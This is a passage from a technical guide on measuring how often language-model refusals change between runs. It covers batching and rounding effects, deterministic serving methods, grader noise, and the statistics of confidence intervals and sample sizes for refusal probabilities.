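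The differences also changed the model's scores. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.2 percentage points in BF16, 5.7 in FP16 and zero in FP32. AIME has 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a larger set of maths problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point. For the two models that did not reason before answering, it was below two points on AIME, which fits the idea that longer responses leave more room for divergence. The study did not test refusals.

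These studies found different effects of batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. The effect probably depends on which kernels the software selects, so an evaluator cannot assume that any batch size is safe.

An evaluator who tests texts of only one length can also wrongly conclude that a server is deterministic. With Qwen2.5-0.5B in BF16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching shifted the logit gap at more than half of all positions when texts were 256 tokens long. At 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any batch size they tried.

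### Other causes

Batch size is not the only thing that changes the order of addition:

- **Prefix caching.** Servers often store the intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as a system prompt, and reuse them. He gives an example with 128 tokens and a kernel that works in blocks of 32. Processed together, they fill four blocks. If 80 tokens come from the cache and 48 are new, some kernels handle the two groups separately and use five blocks, which changes the order of addition.
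- **Splitting long prompts.** A server may process a long prompt in pieces, and LMSYS explains that the cutting point can depend on the length of another user's prompt.
- **Number of GPUs.** When several GPUs share a model, they have to add their partial results together. Two GPUs need only one addition, and a + b always equals b + a. With four GPUs the order can vary.
- **Mixture-of-experts routing.** Some models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this routing is not random in itself but can depend on the rest of the batch and on how the server balances load between experts. A near-tie between two experts could then send a token to a different part of the model.

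Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, changes the weights once and in the same way for every request. This creates a slightly different model with its own refusal probabilities. If two providers quantize the same open model differently, their greedy outputs may not match, even if each provider's outputs are repeatable.

### Making inference repeatable

The simplest remedy for someone who runs their own model is to process one request at a time. This removes the variation caused by other users, but Gond and colleagues note that it makes a server far less efficient. It may still be practical for a few hundred short prompts.

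**Batch-invariant kernels** always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. They are slower because they can't adapt to the workload. In He's test, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses with its standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, now both offer this as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists support for many recent NVIDIA chips and for some from AMD and Intel. LMSYS tested SGLang's version with Qwen3-8B. In normal mode, 50 trials of a prompt gave up to 18 different outputs, and in deterministic mode they always gave one. The average slowdown was 34%.

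The slowdown can be much larger in other conditions. Gond and colleagues measured a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, so the server's total throughput fell by 56%.

These modes do not remove every cause of variation. *Vosti* (2026) reports that both still produced different logits when the researchers varied batch size, the splitting of long prompts and the reuse of cached text. Different logits do not always lead to different tokens, but they can, so an evaluator should test repeatability on their own system instead of relying on the setting's name. Even a mode that works perfectly guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software.

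**Fixing the shape of the batch** slows inference less than using batch-invariant kernels. Many standard kernels give the same result for a request anywhere in the batch, as long as the batch's overall shape stays the same. A server can therefore keep its fast kernels and pad every batch to a fixed size. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that its version of this method added 5% to 7% to the response time in vLLM, while vLLM's batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it. *CoRun* (2026), which also uses padding, reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant inference.

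*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the few values that the software uses to choose a kernel. The system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. All these figures come from the methods' developers, so the slowdowns may differ on other systems.

**Verified speculation** lets the server generate tokens quickly and check them afterwards. In LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, the server generates a run of tokens with its normal kernels and batches. It then recomputes them in a batch of fixed shape, which always uses the same order of addition. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens up to the first difference, takes the next token from the check and continues generating from there.

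LLM-42 guarantees repeatable output for requests flagged as needing it and skips its check for the rest. With one flagged request among 11, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for normal serving and 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. When every request was flagged, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens. The published tests used only Llama 3.1 8B.

Higher precision makes near-ties much less likely to change but does not rule it out. In FP32, 2.2% of responses still differed. Yuan and colleagues say that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. Fewer than 3.4% of responses differed under LayerCast, and it used 34% less memory than full FP32.

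**Fine-tuning** can reduce the number of near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on maths questions with a penalty whenever its top two logits were too close. The share of responses that changed between solo and batched runs was 38%, compared with 54% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. The method adds no overhead when serving the model, but it does not guarantee repeatability, and the benefit did not carry over to programming tasks. Fine-tuning is also unsuitable for measuring an existing model's refusals, because it produces a different model.

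A repeatable result may not represent what users get. If refusal and answering are nearly tied for a prompt, a deterministic server will always produce the same one, while users of a normal server may see both as the load changes.

### What a seed fixes

A seed controls only the random draws, so it has no effect under greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, reusing a seed will usually produce the same token even if the logits shift slightly. If a different batch moved the boundary in the shed example from 0.637 to 0.630, the first token would change only if the random number fell between those values, which happens 0.7% of the time. Every later token carries the same risk, so long responses can still diverge.

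A seed may not guarantee the same random numbers for a request. LMSYS found that the results of PyTorch's standard sampling function, which SGLang had used, depend on the batch. SGLang's deterministic mode instead computes the random numbers from each request's seed. Together with batch-invariant kernels, this is meant to make a sampled response as repeatable as a greedy one.

An evaluator estimating a refusal probability p should use a different seed for each sample. On a fully deterministic server, 100 runs with the same seed would give the same response 100 times, so they would provide no more information about p than a single run. The evaluator should also record every seed so that anyone with the same serving stack can reproduce the samples.

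### What a customer of a closed service can control

A customer using a commercial model through its provider's API can keep the prompt identical, including the system prompt and any stored context. They can request a specific model version if the provider offers one, and may be able to set the temperature and a seed. Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers describe their seed setting as best-effort, because changes to the provider's systems can still alter the output.

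The customer normally has no control over batch size, hardware, number format, kernels or caching. Some APIs return the probabilities of the top few tokens, which can help to identify prompts whose responses might vary. If the two most likely openings are nearly tied and one leads to a refusal, the greedy result could easily change. Without this information, the customer can only repeat the request. Spreading the repeats over different times of day is better, because requests sent together may all run under similar load and make the response look more stable than it is.

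## How often refusals change at temperature zero

Rounding differences can turn a refusal into an answer even at temperature zero, with estimates of how often ranging from about 0.16% to 12%. Kadadekar got the lowest estimate by comparing each prompt's response when run alone with its response in a batch. Larsen ran each prompt five times and found that 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label. The two studies counted different things, and grader errors inflated the raw counts in both.

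### Comparing prompts run alone and in a batch

Kadadekar's paper combines four tests, all with greedy decoding. The first ran three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on a laptop GPU and produced 31,410 graded responses. That test's main part ran each prompt alone and then in batches of 2 to 32, and compared the labels.

Batching changed 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels. The capability prompts, mostly multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science, served as a control. Equal rates would have suggested that the models were unstable in general, with no special effect on safety.

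A safety label can change for reasons other than a changed refusal, because the safety prompts included questions that test for social bias and belief in common misconceptions, as well as harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). If a model gave a stereotyped answer when a question was run alone and a neutral one when it was run in a batch, that would also count as a safety flip. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), which describes the second of the project's four tests, lists 470 safety prompts, of which only 220 tested refusals.

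Most changes in wording did not change the label. The project repeated the local test with 187 prompts per model, chosen because they seemed close to a boundary between labels. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) reports that batching changed the text of 7% to 11% of responses in this repeated test, but only 1.68% of safety labels (27 of 1,605) and 0.42% of capability labels (5 of 1,200).

Some of the flips were scoring errors. The rule that detected refusals searched for set phrases and did not recognise curly apostrophes, so a refusal containing one could be scored as an answer. Fixing this bug removed five of the 49 candidate flips in an early check, all from a single prompt.

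A single reviewer judged 17 of 63 candidate flips (27%) to be real changes. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) gives the automated flip rate as 0.6%, and 27% of that is the corrected rate of about 0.16%. Using the more precise automated rate of 0.51% would give 0.14%.

The 0.16% figure is uncertain because the review covered only 63 cases. The share of real flips could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 39%, which would put the overall rate between 0.11% and 0.23%. The review also covered only candidates that automated scoring had flagged, so it could not find real changes that the scoring had missed, and the true rate could be higher than 0.16%. For example, a phrase-matching rule would give the same label to two responses that both open with "I can't help with that", even if one went on to give instructions.

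### Differences between models

The second test extended the comparison to 15 models and 106,020 graded responses. There was no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than capability. In the first seven models, 0.63% of safety labels and 0.47% of capability labels changed. In the next eight, the rates were 0.85% for safety and 1.09% for capability. The pooled rates were 0.75% and 0.80%, respectively.

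The models differed much more from each other. The safety flip rate was 0.00% for TinyLlama 1.1B and 2.39% for phi-2. A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model refuses reliably, because a model that seldom refuses has few refusals that could flip. SmolLM2 1.7B, for instance, refused only 25 prompts when each prompt was run alone.

Kadadekar found that the best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was output instability, the share of responses whose text changed at all between the solo run and the batch. The correlation was 0.909, but with only 15 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 0.97. The type of safety training did not predict the flip rate (p = 0.942), and neither did the share of prompts a model refused in the solo run.

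Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method. A phrase-matching rule always gives identical texts the same label, so a label can flip only if the text changes. When more texts change, the rule may also mislabel more reworded refusals. Nobody reviewed the flips in this test by hand. If most of them were scoring errors, as in the local test, the correlation may mainly show that scoring errors are more common when the text is unstable.

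Output instability is still a useful first check because it needs no grader. Banterhearts Research Lab suggests extra monitoring when batching changes more than 15% of a model's responses, a level that corresponded to a safety flip rate above 1% in these models. The lab derived this threshold from the same 15 models in which it found the correlation, so it needs testing on other models.

### The effect of neighbouring requests

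The third test varied which other prompts shared the batch. It used three models, a batch size of 8 and five conditions, and produced 14,250 graded responses. The mix of prompts had no detectable effect on the overall rate of safe responses.

This test could not reliably detect differences smaller than 4.7 percentage points, about nine times the flip rate in the local test. The researchers could confirm that the prompts had run in the same batch for only 22.1% of the observations. In the worst case, where none of the others did, the effect on prompts that shared a batch would have to be about 21 points to produce a 4.7-point difference overall.

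A null result is nevertheless what the mechanism predicts, since the content of other requests does not enter the prompt's own calculation.

The direction of flips probably depends on the models and prompts. In this test, 28 of the 31 flips with a clear direction were towards a less safe response, but the other tests do not support the conclusion that batching weakens refusals. In the local test, 26 of 44 candidate flips were in the unsafe direction, a split that chance could easily produce. In the 15-model extension, 159 flips were from answering to refusing and only 81 were the other way. The 31 flips may also include the same prompts more than once, which would make them weaker evidence. *Technical Report 143* (Banterhearts Research Lab, 2026) describes 468 safety prompts per model in each condition, and a prompt near a boundary could flip in several conditions.

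### Testing whether kernels cause the flips

Kadadekar's fourth test checked the proposed cause directly by rerunning 55 cases from the local test in which automated scoring had recorded a flip. Each prompt ran alone and in its batch on an H100, a data-centre GPU, once with vLLM's standard kernels and once with its batch-invariant kernels.

| Kernels | Labels that changed | Texts that changed |
|---|---|---|
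| Standard | 22 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Batch-invariant | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

If the choice of kernel made no difference, the chance of such a one-sided result for the labels would be about one in two million. The response texts are stronger evidence, because grader error cannot explain why all 55 pairs became identical. Batch-dependent arithmetic caused the differences on this system.

The 40% flip rate with standard kernels does not measure how often ordinary prompts flip, because every case had already flipped once. It is more surprising that 33 cases did not flip again. A likely reason is the change of GPU, since different hardware can round differently and so resolve a near-tie the other way.

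The test also contains little evidence about refusals in particular. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) shows that 10 of the 22 flips came from questions about social bias, 8 from questions about misconceptions and only 4 from jailbreak prompts. Nobody reviewed those 4 flips by hand. The test covered three small models on one version of vLLM, so other systems need their own tests.

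### Repeating the same prompt five times

Larsen's greedy runs used larger models and no deterministic settings. For two of the four models, Larsen also checked how often all five responses to a prompt were byte-for-byte identical.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with five identical responses | 643 of 876 (73.4%) | 154 of 876 (17.6%) |
| Prompts with more than one label | about 45 (5.1%) | 81 (9.2%) |
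| Of these, prompts with identical responses | 1 | 9 |

Qwen's text varied for about three times as many prompts as Llama's, but its flip rate was less than twice as high. Among prompts with varying text, about 19% of Llama's and 10% of Qwen's got more than one label. This may be because Llama repeats short refusals word for word, which would mean that the prompts where its text varies are mostly borderline. Text instability predicted flips less well here than in Kadadekar's 15 models, but two models are too few to show that the pattern fails in general.

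### Why 0.16% and 5–12% are not comparable

The two studies differ in almost every part of the measurement.

| | Kadadekar, local test | Larsen, greedy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One solo response against one batched response | One prompt over five responses |
| Labels | Refusal or answer, for prompts that test refusals | Refusal, partial answer or answer |
| Prompts | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, bias and truthfulness questions | Harmful requests, including many for copyrighted text |
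| Models | Three with 1–3 billion parameters | Four with 7–12 billion parameters |
| Longest response | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Grader | Automated scoring, then one human reviewer | Claude 3.5 Haiku at temperature 1.0 |
| Result | 0.51% before review, about 0.16% after | 4.9% to 12.0%, without human review |

A flip rate over five responses can be converted into a range for how often pairs of responses disagree. Five responses form ten pairs. If the responses don't all get the same label, at least four pairs disagree (a 4–1 split) and, with three possible labels, at most eight do (a 2–2–1 split). A flip rate of 4.9% to 12.0% therefore means that between about 2% and 10% of pairs disagreed.

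That is still several times Kadadekar's rate before review. Partial answers probably explain some of the gap, since they add a second boundary that a response can cross. Longer responses also have more chances to diverge, and requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category in Larsen's data. The graders also fail in different ways, since a phrase-matching rule always gives the same text the same label, while a language model at temperature 1.0 may not.

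Neither study shows how much each difference contributes. Evaluators who need a particular model's flip rate have to measure it, because the published rates could be too high or too low for that model by a factor of ten or more.

### How grader noise creates flips

Grader noise occurs when a grader gives the same text different labels. Larsen checked identical responses and found that at least 9 of Qwen's 81 greedy flips came from the grader alone.

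The real number of flips due to grader noise is probably higher, since the check could not examine prompts whose text varied. Nine of the 154 identical sets is 5.8%. If that rate held for all 876 prompts, grader noise would explain about 51 of the 81 flips, though the rate may differ for prompts whose text varied.

The data do not support that conclusion, for several reasons:

- The 154 prompts are not a random sample. A prompt that gets exactly the same response five times may well get a short, standard refusal that is easy to label. The grader could be less consistent on the longer and more varied responses to other prompts, or the few difficult cases could happen to fall among the 154.
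- Nine cases are too few for a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 11%, which corresponds to anything from 27 to 94 of the 876 prompts.
- The sources of variation overlap. If the text varies and the grader is also inconsistent, the prompt still counts as a single flip, so the number due to the grader cannot simply be subtracted from the total.

One model's rate can't be used for another, since Llama's is far lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which audited language-model graders using 6,642 human-verified labels, also found that the graders' reliability depends on which model wrote the text, because models differ in style.

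Larsen also reports the grader's noise per pair of identical responses, which does not depend on how many times each prompt ran. Across all temperatures, the grader labeled the two responses differently in 0.44% of Llama pairs and 3.61% of Qwen pairs.

Small error rates matter because the flip rate counts a prompt as unstable after a single odd label. Suppose a model refuses a prompt every time, and the grader independently mislabels each refusal as an answer with probability e. The chance of at least one apparent flip among k samples is

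P(apparent flip) = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ − eᵏ

The last term covers the very unlikely case in which the grader gets every label wrong, so the samples agree again. The table shows how quickly false flips build up.

| Share of refusals the grader misses (e) | 2 samples | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 33% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 23% | 64% |

A grader that misses 2% of refusals would make a model that always refuses appear to flip in 33% of sets of 20 runs. That is higher than the flip rates Larsen found over 20 runs, which ranged from 18% to 28%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every response. In practice they tend to cluster on a few hard-to-grade responses, which produces fewer false flips for the same average error rate.

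### Separating grader noise from changes in the response

Grading every response twice gives a better estimate than relying on responses that happen to match. Take two responses to the same prompt, and suppose the grader labels them as refusals with probabilities r₁ and r₂. If the grader labels each response once, the chance that the two labels differ is

D = r₁(1 − r₂) + r₂(1 − r₁)

If the grader instead labels the same response twice, the labels differ with probability 2r₁(1 − r₁) for one response and 2r₂(1 − r₂) for the other. Call the average of these two probabilities G. Subtracting it from D leaves

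D − G = (r₁ − r₂)²

The result is 0 if the grader treats the two responses alike, and 1 if it always labels one a refusal and the other an answer.

For example, if r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.8, the two responses get different labels 26% of the time, but grading a single response twice gives different labels 25% of the time on average, so almost all of the apparent instability comes from the grader. The same subtraction works for averages over a list. If 5% of response pairs get different labels and 2% of responses change label when graded again, differences between the responses account for the remaining three percentage points.

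Those three points can still include grading errors. A grader that always misses refusals with curly apostrophes would have G = 0, because it repeats the mistake every time, but it would still report a flip whenever the punctuation changed. Regrading measures only a grader's random errors, so a person has to read the responses to find the consistent ones.

A second automated grader can help to find them, although the comparison is hard to interpret. Larsen also graded the Llama 3.1 8B responses with Llama 3.1 70B and got a flip rate of 32% over all 20 runs, compared with 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the grader. The higher rate came from Llama 3.1 70B even though it graded at temperature zero, with no random sampling.

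The two graders agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Among the disagreements, the Llama grader recorded a refusal and Claude recorded an answer in 940 cases, while the reverse happened in 6.

Keeping only the responses on which both graders agreed reduced the flip rate for these two models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as grader noise. The graders disagree most on borderline responses, so removing those responses also removes some real changes by the model. The graders may also share errors, which the filter would not remove.

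### Graders at temperature zero

Setting a language-model grader's temperature to zero reduces its noise, but the grader still has the same problem with near-ties as the model it grades. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this on aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set a temperature or a seed for its grader, so the provider used its default temperature of 1.0. On items close to the pass mark, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs.

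Tamba then set the temperature to zero. The full experiment made 690 calls to graders from two providers under several sampling settings. Even with top-k set to 1, which leaves only the top-scoring token, verdicts varied on one or two of seven borderline items. The share of ordinary responses with unstable labels is probably much lower, because these items were borderline.

Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as graders can only measure the noise and average over repeated gradings.

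Other work on graders points the same way:

- *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some models used to judge which of two responses was safer changed their votes between runs at temperature zero. It attributes this partly to the inference software and partly to near-ties in the grader's own scores. A changed vote may simply mean that the two responses are about equally safe. The paper recommends repeating the runs and averaging the results.
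- *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 responses five times each. The average standard deviation of the scores for a response was 1.01 at temperature 1 and 0.07 at temperature zero.
- Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose repeatedly between the same two responses. The share of choices that differed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one grader and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other when the temperature went from 1 to zero.

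Yagubyan's remaining 2.8% and 7.9% may come from the order of the two responses rather than random noise. The main experiment shuffled that order between trials, and one grader tended to choose whichever response came first. If the temperature-zero trials also shuffled the order, a perfectly repeatable grader could still have changed its choice. None of these three studies measured refusal labels, so they support the general point about temperature but don't establish an error rate for refusals.

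A rule that matches phrases always labels the same text the same way, so it avoids this noise. But it makes the kind of error that accounted for most of the candidate flips in Kadadekar's local test.

### How to measure flips on a particular system

An evaluator can combine these checks into one procedure, comparing the texts first because that takes little effort and settles most cases without a grader.

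1. **Run each prompt alone, then under load.** Run it alone at least twice, since a difference between solo runs means that something other than batching is changing the output. Then run it at the batch sizes and traffic levels that users will experience. For a closed service, repeat the prompts at quiet and busy times instead. Include some multiple-choice questions as a control, to see whether refusals change more often than other answers.

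2. **Compare the texts before the labels.** If two responses are identical, the model's behaviour did not change, and any difference in their labels is grader error. Record the share of responses whose text changed, because a high share is an early sign that labels may be unstable too.

3. **Grade the responses and count the flips.** Use the same grader, instructions and settings throughout, and set the grader's temperature explicitly if the provider allows it. Report the result as a share of response pairs as well as a share of prompts, so that others can compare it with studies that used a different number of runs.

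4. **Grade the same texts again.** Include responses whose text changed between runs, because a check restricted to matching responses may cover only the easy cases. The share of labels that change gives G, which can be subtracted from the share of response pairs that got different labels.

5. **Review the flips by hand.** The reviewer should not know which response came from the solo run. A second reviewer makes it possible to measure how often people disagree about the same pair. They should also read a random sample of pairs whose text changed but whose labels did not, to find real changes that the grader missed.

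Suppose an evaluator runs each of 1,000 prompts once alone and once under load. The response text changes for 90 prompts, and the refusal label changes for 12 of those. Reviewers decide that 4 of the 12 are real changes and find no others in a sample of the remaining 78. The estimated flip rate is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.0%. Testing fewer prompts could easily miss the flips. If the true rate were 0.16%, comparing one pair of runs for each of 500 prompts would have a 45% chance of showing no flips.

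## How many samples one prompt needs

The number of samples a prompt needs depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, a majority of three samples will be refusals 97% of the time, so three are usually enough to find the more common outcome. For the same prompt, 29 samples give a 95% chance of seeing both a refusal and an answer, and estimating the refusal probability to within five percentage points takes about 139.

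### Estimating the refusal probability

Suppose the samples are independent and the model refuses each one with the same probability p. The number of refusals x among k samples then follows the binomial distribution:

P(x refusals) = C(k, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˣ

Here C(k, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the k samples are refusals. The obvious estimate of p is the observed share, x/k. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from p, is

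SE = √( p(1 − p) / k )

If each refusal counts as 1 and each answer as 0, a single sample has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. Averaging k independent samples divides the variance by k, so the standard error of the measured refusal rate is √(p(1 − p)/k), and halving it takes four times as many samples. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 samples and 5 points with 100.

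A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Setting 1.96 × SE equal to a chosen margin h and solving for k gives

k = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

| Refusal probability | Samples for ±10 points | Samples for ±5 points | Samples for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 35 | 139 | 865 |

The evaluator does not know p in advance, so the safe choice is to plan for p = 0.5, which needs the most samples. The evaluator can reduce the number of samples by taking about 20 first and using the result to decide how many more to take.

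These margins cover sampling error only, not errors by the grader.

### Intervals for small numbers of samples

The planning formula rests on a normal approximation, which treats the estimate as following a symmetric bell curve around p. Many textbooks use the same approximation to calculate the interval itself:

x/k ± 1.96 × √( (x/k)(1 − x/k) / k )

This interval fails when every sample gets the same label. If the model refuses five times in five, x/k is 1, the expression under the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies complete certainty after five samples. But a prompt with p = 0.9 produces five refusals in a row 59% of the time, and one with p = 0.7 does so 17% of the time. When x/k is close to 0 or 1, the interval can also include impossible values. For 19 refusals in 20, it runs from 85% to 105%.

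The bootstrap, a popular alternative, draws new sets of samples at random from the observed ones and measures how much the estimate varies between sets. It has the same defect, because if all five observed samples are refusals, every new set contains only refusals and the estimate doesn't vary.

The **Wilson interval** avoids this problem by calculating the standard error at each candidate value of p instead of at the estimate. It includes every p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. With z = 1.96, its limits are

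[ x + z²/2 ± z × √( x(k − x)/k + z²/4 ) ] / (k + z²)

The **exact interval**, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the value of p at which the chance of x or more refusals is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which the chance of x or fewer is 2.5%. When all k samples are refusals, the lower limit solves pᵏ = 0.025.

The next table gives the lower 95% limit for a prompt that the model refused every time.

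| Result | Wilson lower limit | Exact lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal in 1 | 21% | 2.5% |
| 3 in 3 | 44% | 29% |
| 5 in 5 | 57% | 48% |
| 10 in 10 | 72% | 69% |
| 20 in 20 | 84% | 83% |
| 50 in 50 | 93% | 93% |
| 100 in 100 | 96% | 96% |

Five refusals in five runs are therefore compatible with a prompt that the model answers about half the time. Even 20 refusals in 20 are compatible with an answer on roughly one run in six. Likewise, if the model answers all five times, the upper limit on p is 43% (Wilson) or 52% (exact).

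Mixed results give wide intervals too. For 12 refusals in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78% and the exact interval from 36% to 81%.

The exact interval contains the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is, but it is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is narrower and contains p about 95% of the time on average, though less often for some values of p. At p = 0.9 with five samples, for example, the exact interval contains p 99% of the time, the Wilson interval 92%, and the normal interval 40%.

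Taking more samples does not reliably make the normal interval more accurate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true value. At p = 0.5, the figure is 95.1% with 17 samples, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. With 100 samples, it is 95.2% at p = 0.106 and 91.1% at p = 0.107. These jumps occur because the number of refusals must be a whole number, so a small change in p or k can leave the true value just outside the interval for one possible count.

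Common textbook rules, such as requiring at least five expected refusals and five expected answers, do not prevent this. The case of 40 samples at p = 0.5 meets that rule, with 20 of each expected. For 40 samples or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that behaves very similarly. For more than 40, they prefer a simplified method that adds about two refusals and two answers to the counts and then applies the normal formula.

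Evaluations of language models have the same problem. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated results for models with known success rates, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals performed well at every size. The study simulated one response to each of many questions, but the same arithmetic applies to many responses to one prompt.

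Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that initially treats every value of p as equally likely. After five refusals in five, it runs from 54% to 99.6%. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates all three of these better alternatives to the normal interval in a line or two of code. The Wilson interval is a sensible default for reporting p. The exact interval suits a claim that must hold in the worst case, such as "the model refuses this prompt at least 80% of the time".

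### Finding the more common outcome

Sometimes the evaluator needs only a yes-or-no label for each prompt. The usual method is to take an odd number of samples and use the majority label. With three samples, the majority is a refusal if all three are refusals or exactly two are:

P(majority refuses) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 65%. A single sample would be right 60% of the time, so the two extra samples add only five percentage points.

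| Refusal probability | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 9 is right | Samples needed to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 57% | 59% | 62% | about 270 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 68% | 73% | about 65 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 84% | 90% | about 15 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 94% | 98% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 99% | over 99% | 3 |

Majority voting works least well for borderline prompts, where a single sample is also least reliable. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the refusal probability p and 0.5, so a prompt with p = 0.55 needs roughly four times as many as one with p = 0.6.

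Because p is unknown, the evaluator can't look up the right row but can check whether the whole confidence interval lies on one side of 50%. For the exact interval to lie above 50%, the evaluator needs at least six samples if all are refusals, or at least 15 refusals in 20 samples. If the interval still includes 50% after a reasonable number of samples, "borderline" is a more accurate label than "refusal" or "answer".

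A majority label also hides the difference between a prompt with p = 0.6 and one with p = 0.99. With three possible labels, there may be no majority, since three samples can produce one refusal, one partial answer and one answer.

### Seeing at least one flip

Among k samples with two possible labels, the only ways to avoid a flip are for all of them to be refusals or for all of them to be answers. The chance of at least one flip is therefore

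P(flip) = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

With k = 2, this equals the rerun disagreement, 2p(1 − p).

| Refusal probability | 2 samples | 5 samples | 20 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | over 99% | 6 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 83% | over 99% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 18% | 299 |

Five samples will show a flip for nearly every prompt with p near 0.5, but not for most prompts with p = 0.9. Seeing no flip never proves that p is exactly 0 or 1. At T = 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, every response has some positive probability, so almost any prompt would flip with enough samples. It is more useful to test whether the less common outcome occurs more often than some chosen rate. When that rate is very small, estimating it requires other methods.

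The flip rate of a whole list rises more slowly with k than one might expect from this formula, because most prompts have p very close to 0 or 1. In Larsen's data, the flip rate over five seeds averaged 14.5% across the four temperatures. If every prompt independently had a 14.5% chance of flipping in each set of five, at least 46% would flip over all 20 runs. The actual figure was 24.9%, so much of the instability must come from the same prompts flipping repeatedly.

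Published counts for each prompt make it possible to compare studies that used different values of k. Given x refusals among K samples, the chance that a random subset of k of them would contain a flip is

1 − [ C(x, k) + C(K − x, k) ] / C(K, k)

where C(n, k) is zero if k is larger than n. For a prompt with 18 refusals in 20, this gives 45% for subsets of five and 19% for pairs. Averaging the results over all prompts converts a 20-sample flip rate into a 5-sample one. The conversion works only downwards, since five samples contain too little information to predict what 20 would have found.

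### Are three samples enough?

Larsen gives some of the most specific published advice on how many samples to draw, based on Llama 3.1 8B responses labelled by Llama 3.1 70B. Larsen drew a few of each prompt's 20 responses at random and checked whether their most common label matched the most common label among all 20. A second analysis did the same separately for the five responses at each temperature.

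| Samples drawn | All temperatures pooled | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

The figures of 100% are true by construction, because drawing all the responses always reproduces their own most common label.

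The same circularity inflates the figures above them. Three responses drawn from a set of five make up more than half of the set they are supposed to predict. For a prompt with two possible labels and p = 0.6, the majority of three matches the majority of the same five responses 83% of the time, but it matches the outcome that is truly more common only 65% of the time. At p = 0.5, neither outcome is more common, yet the agreement is still 81%.

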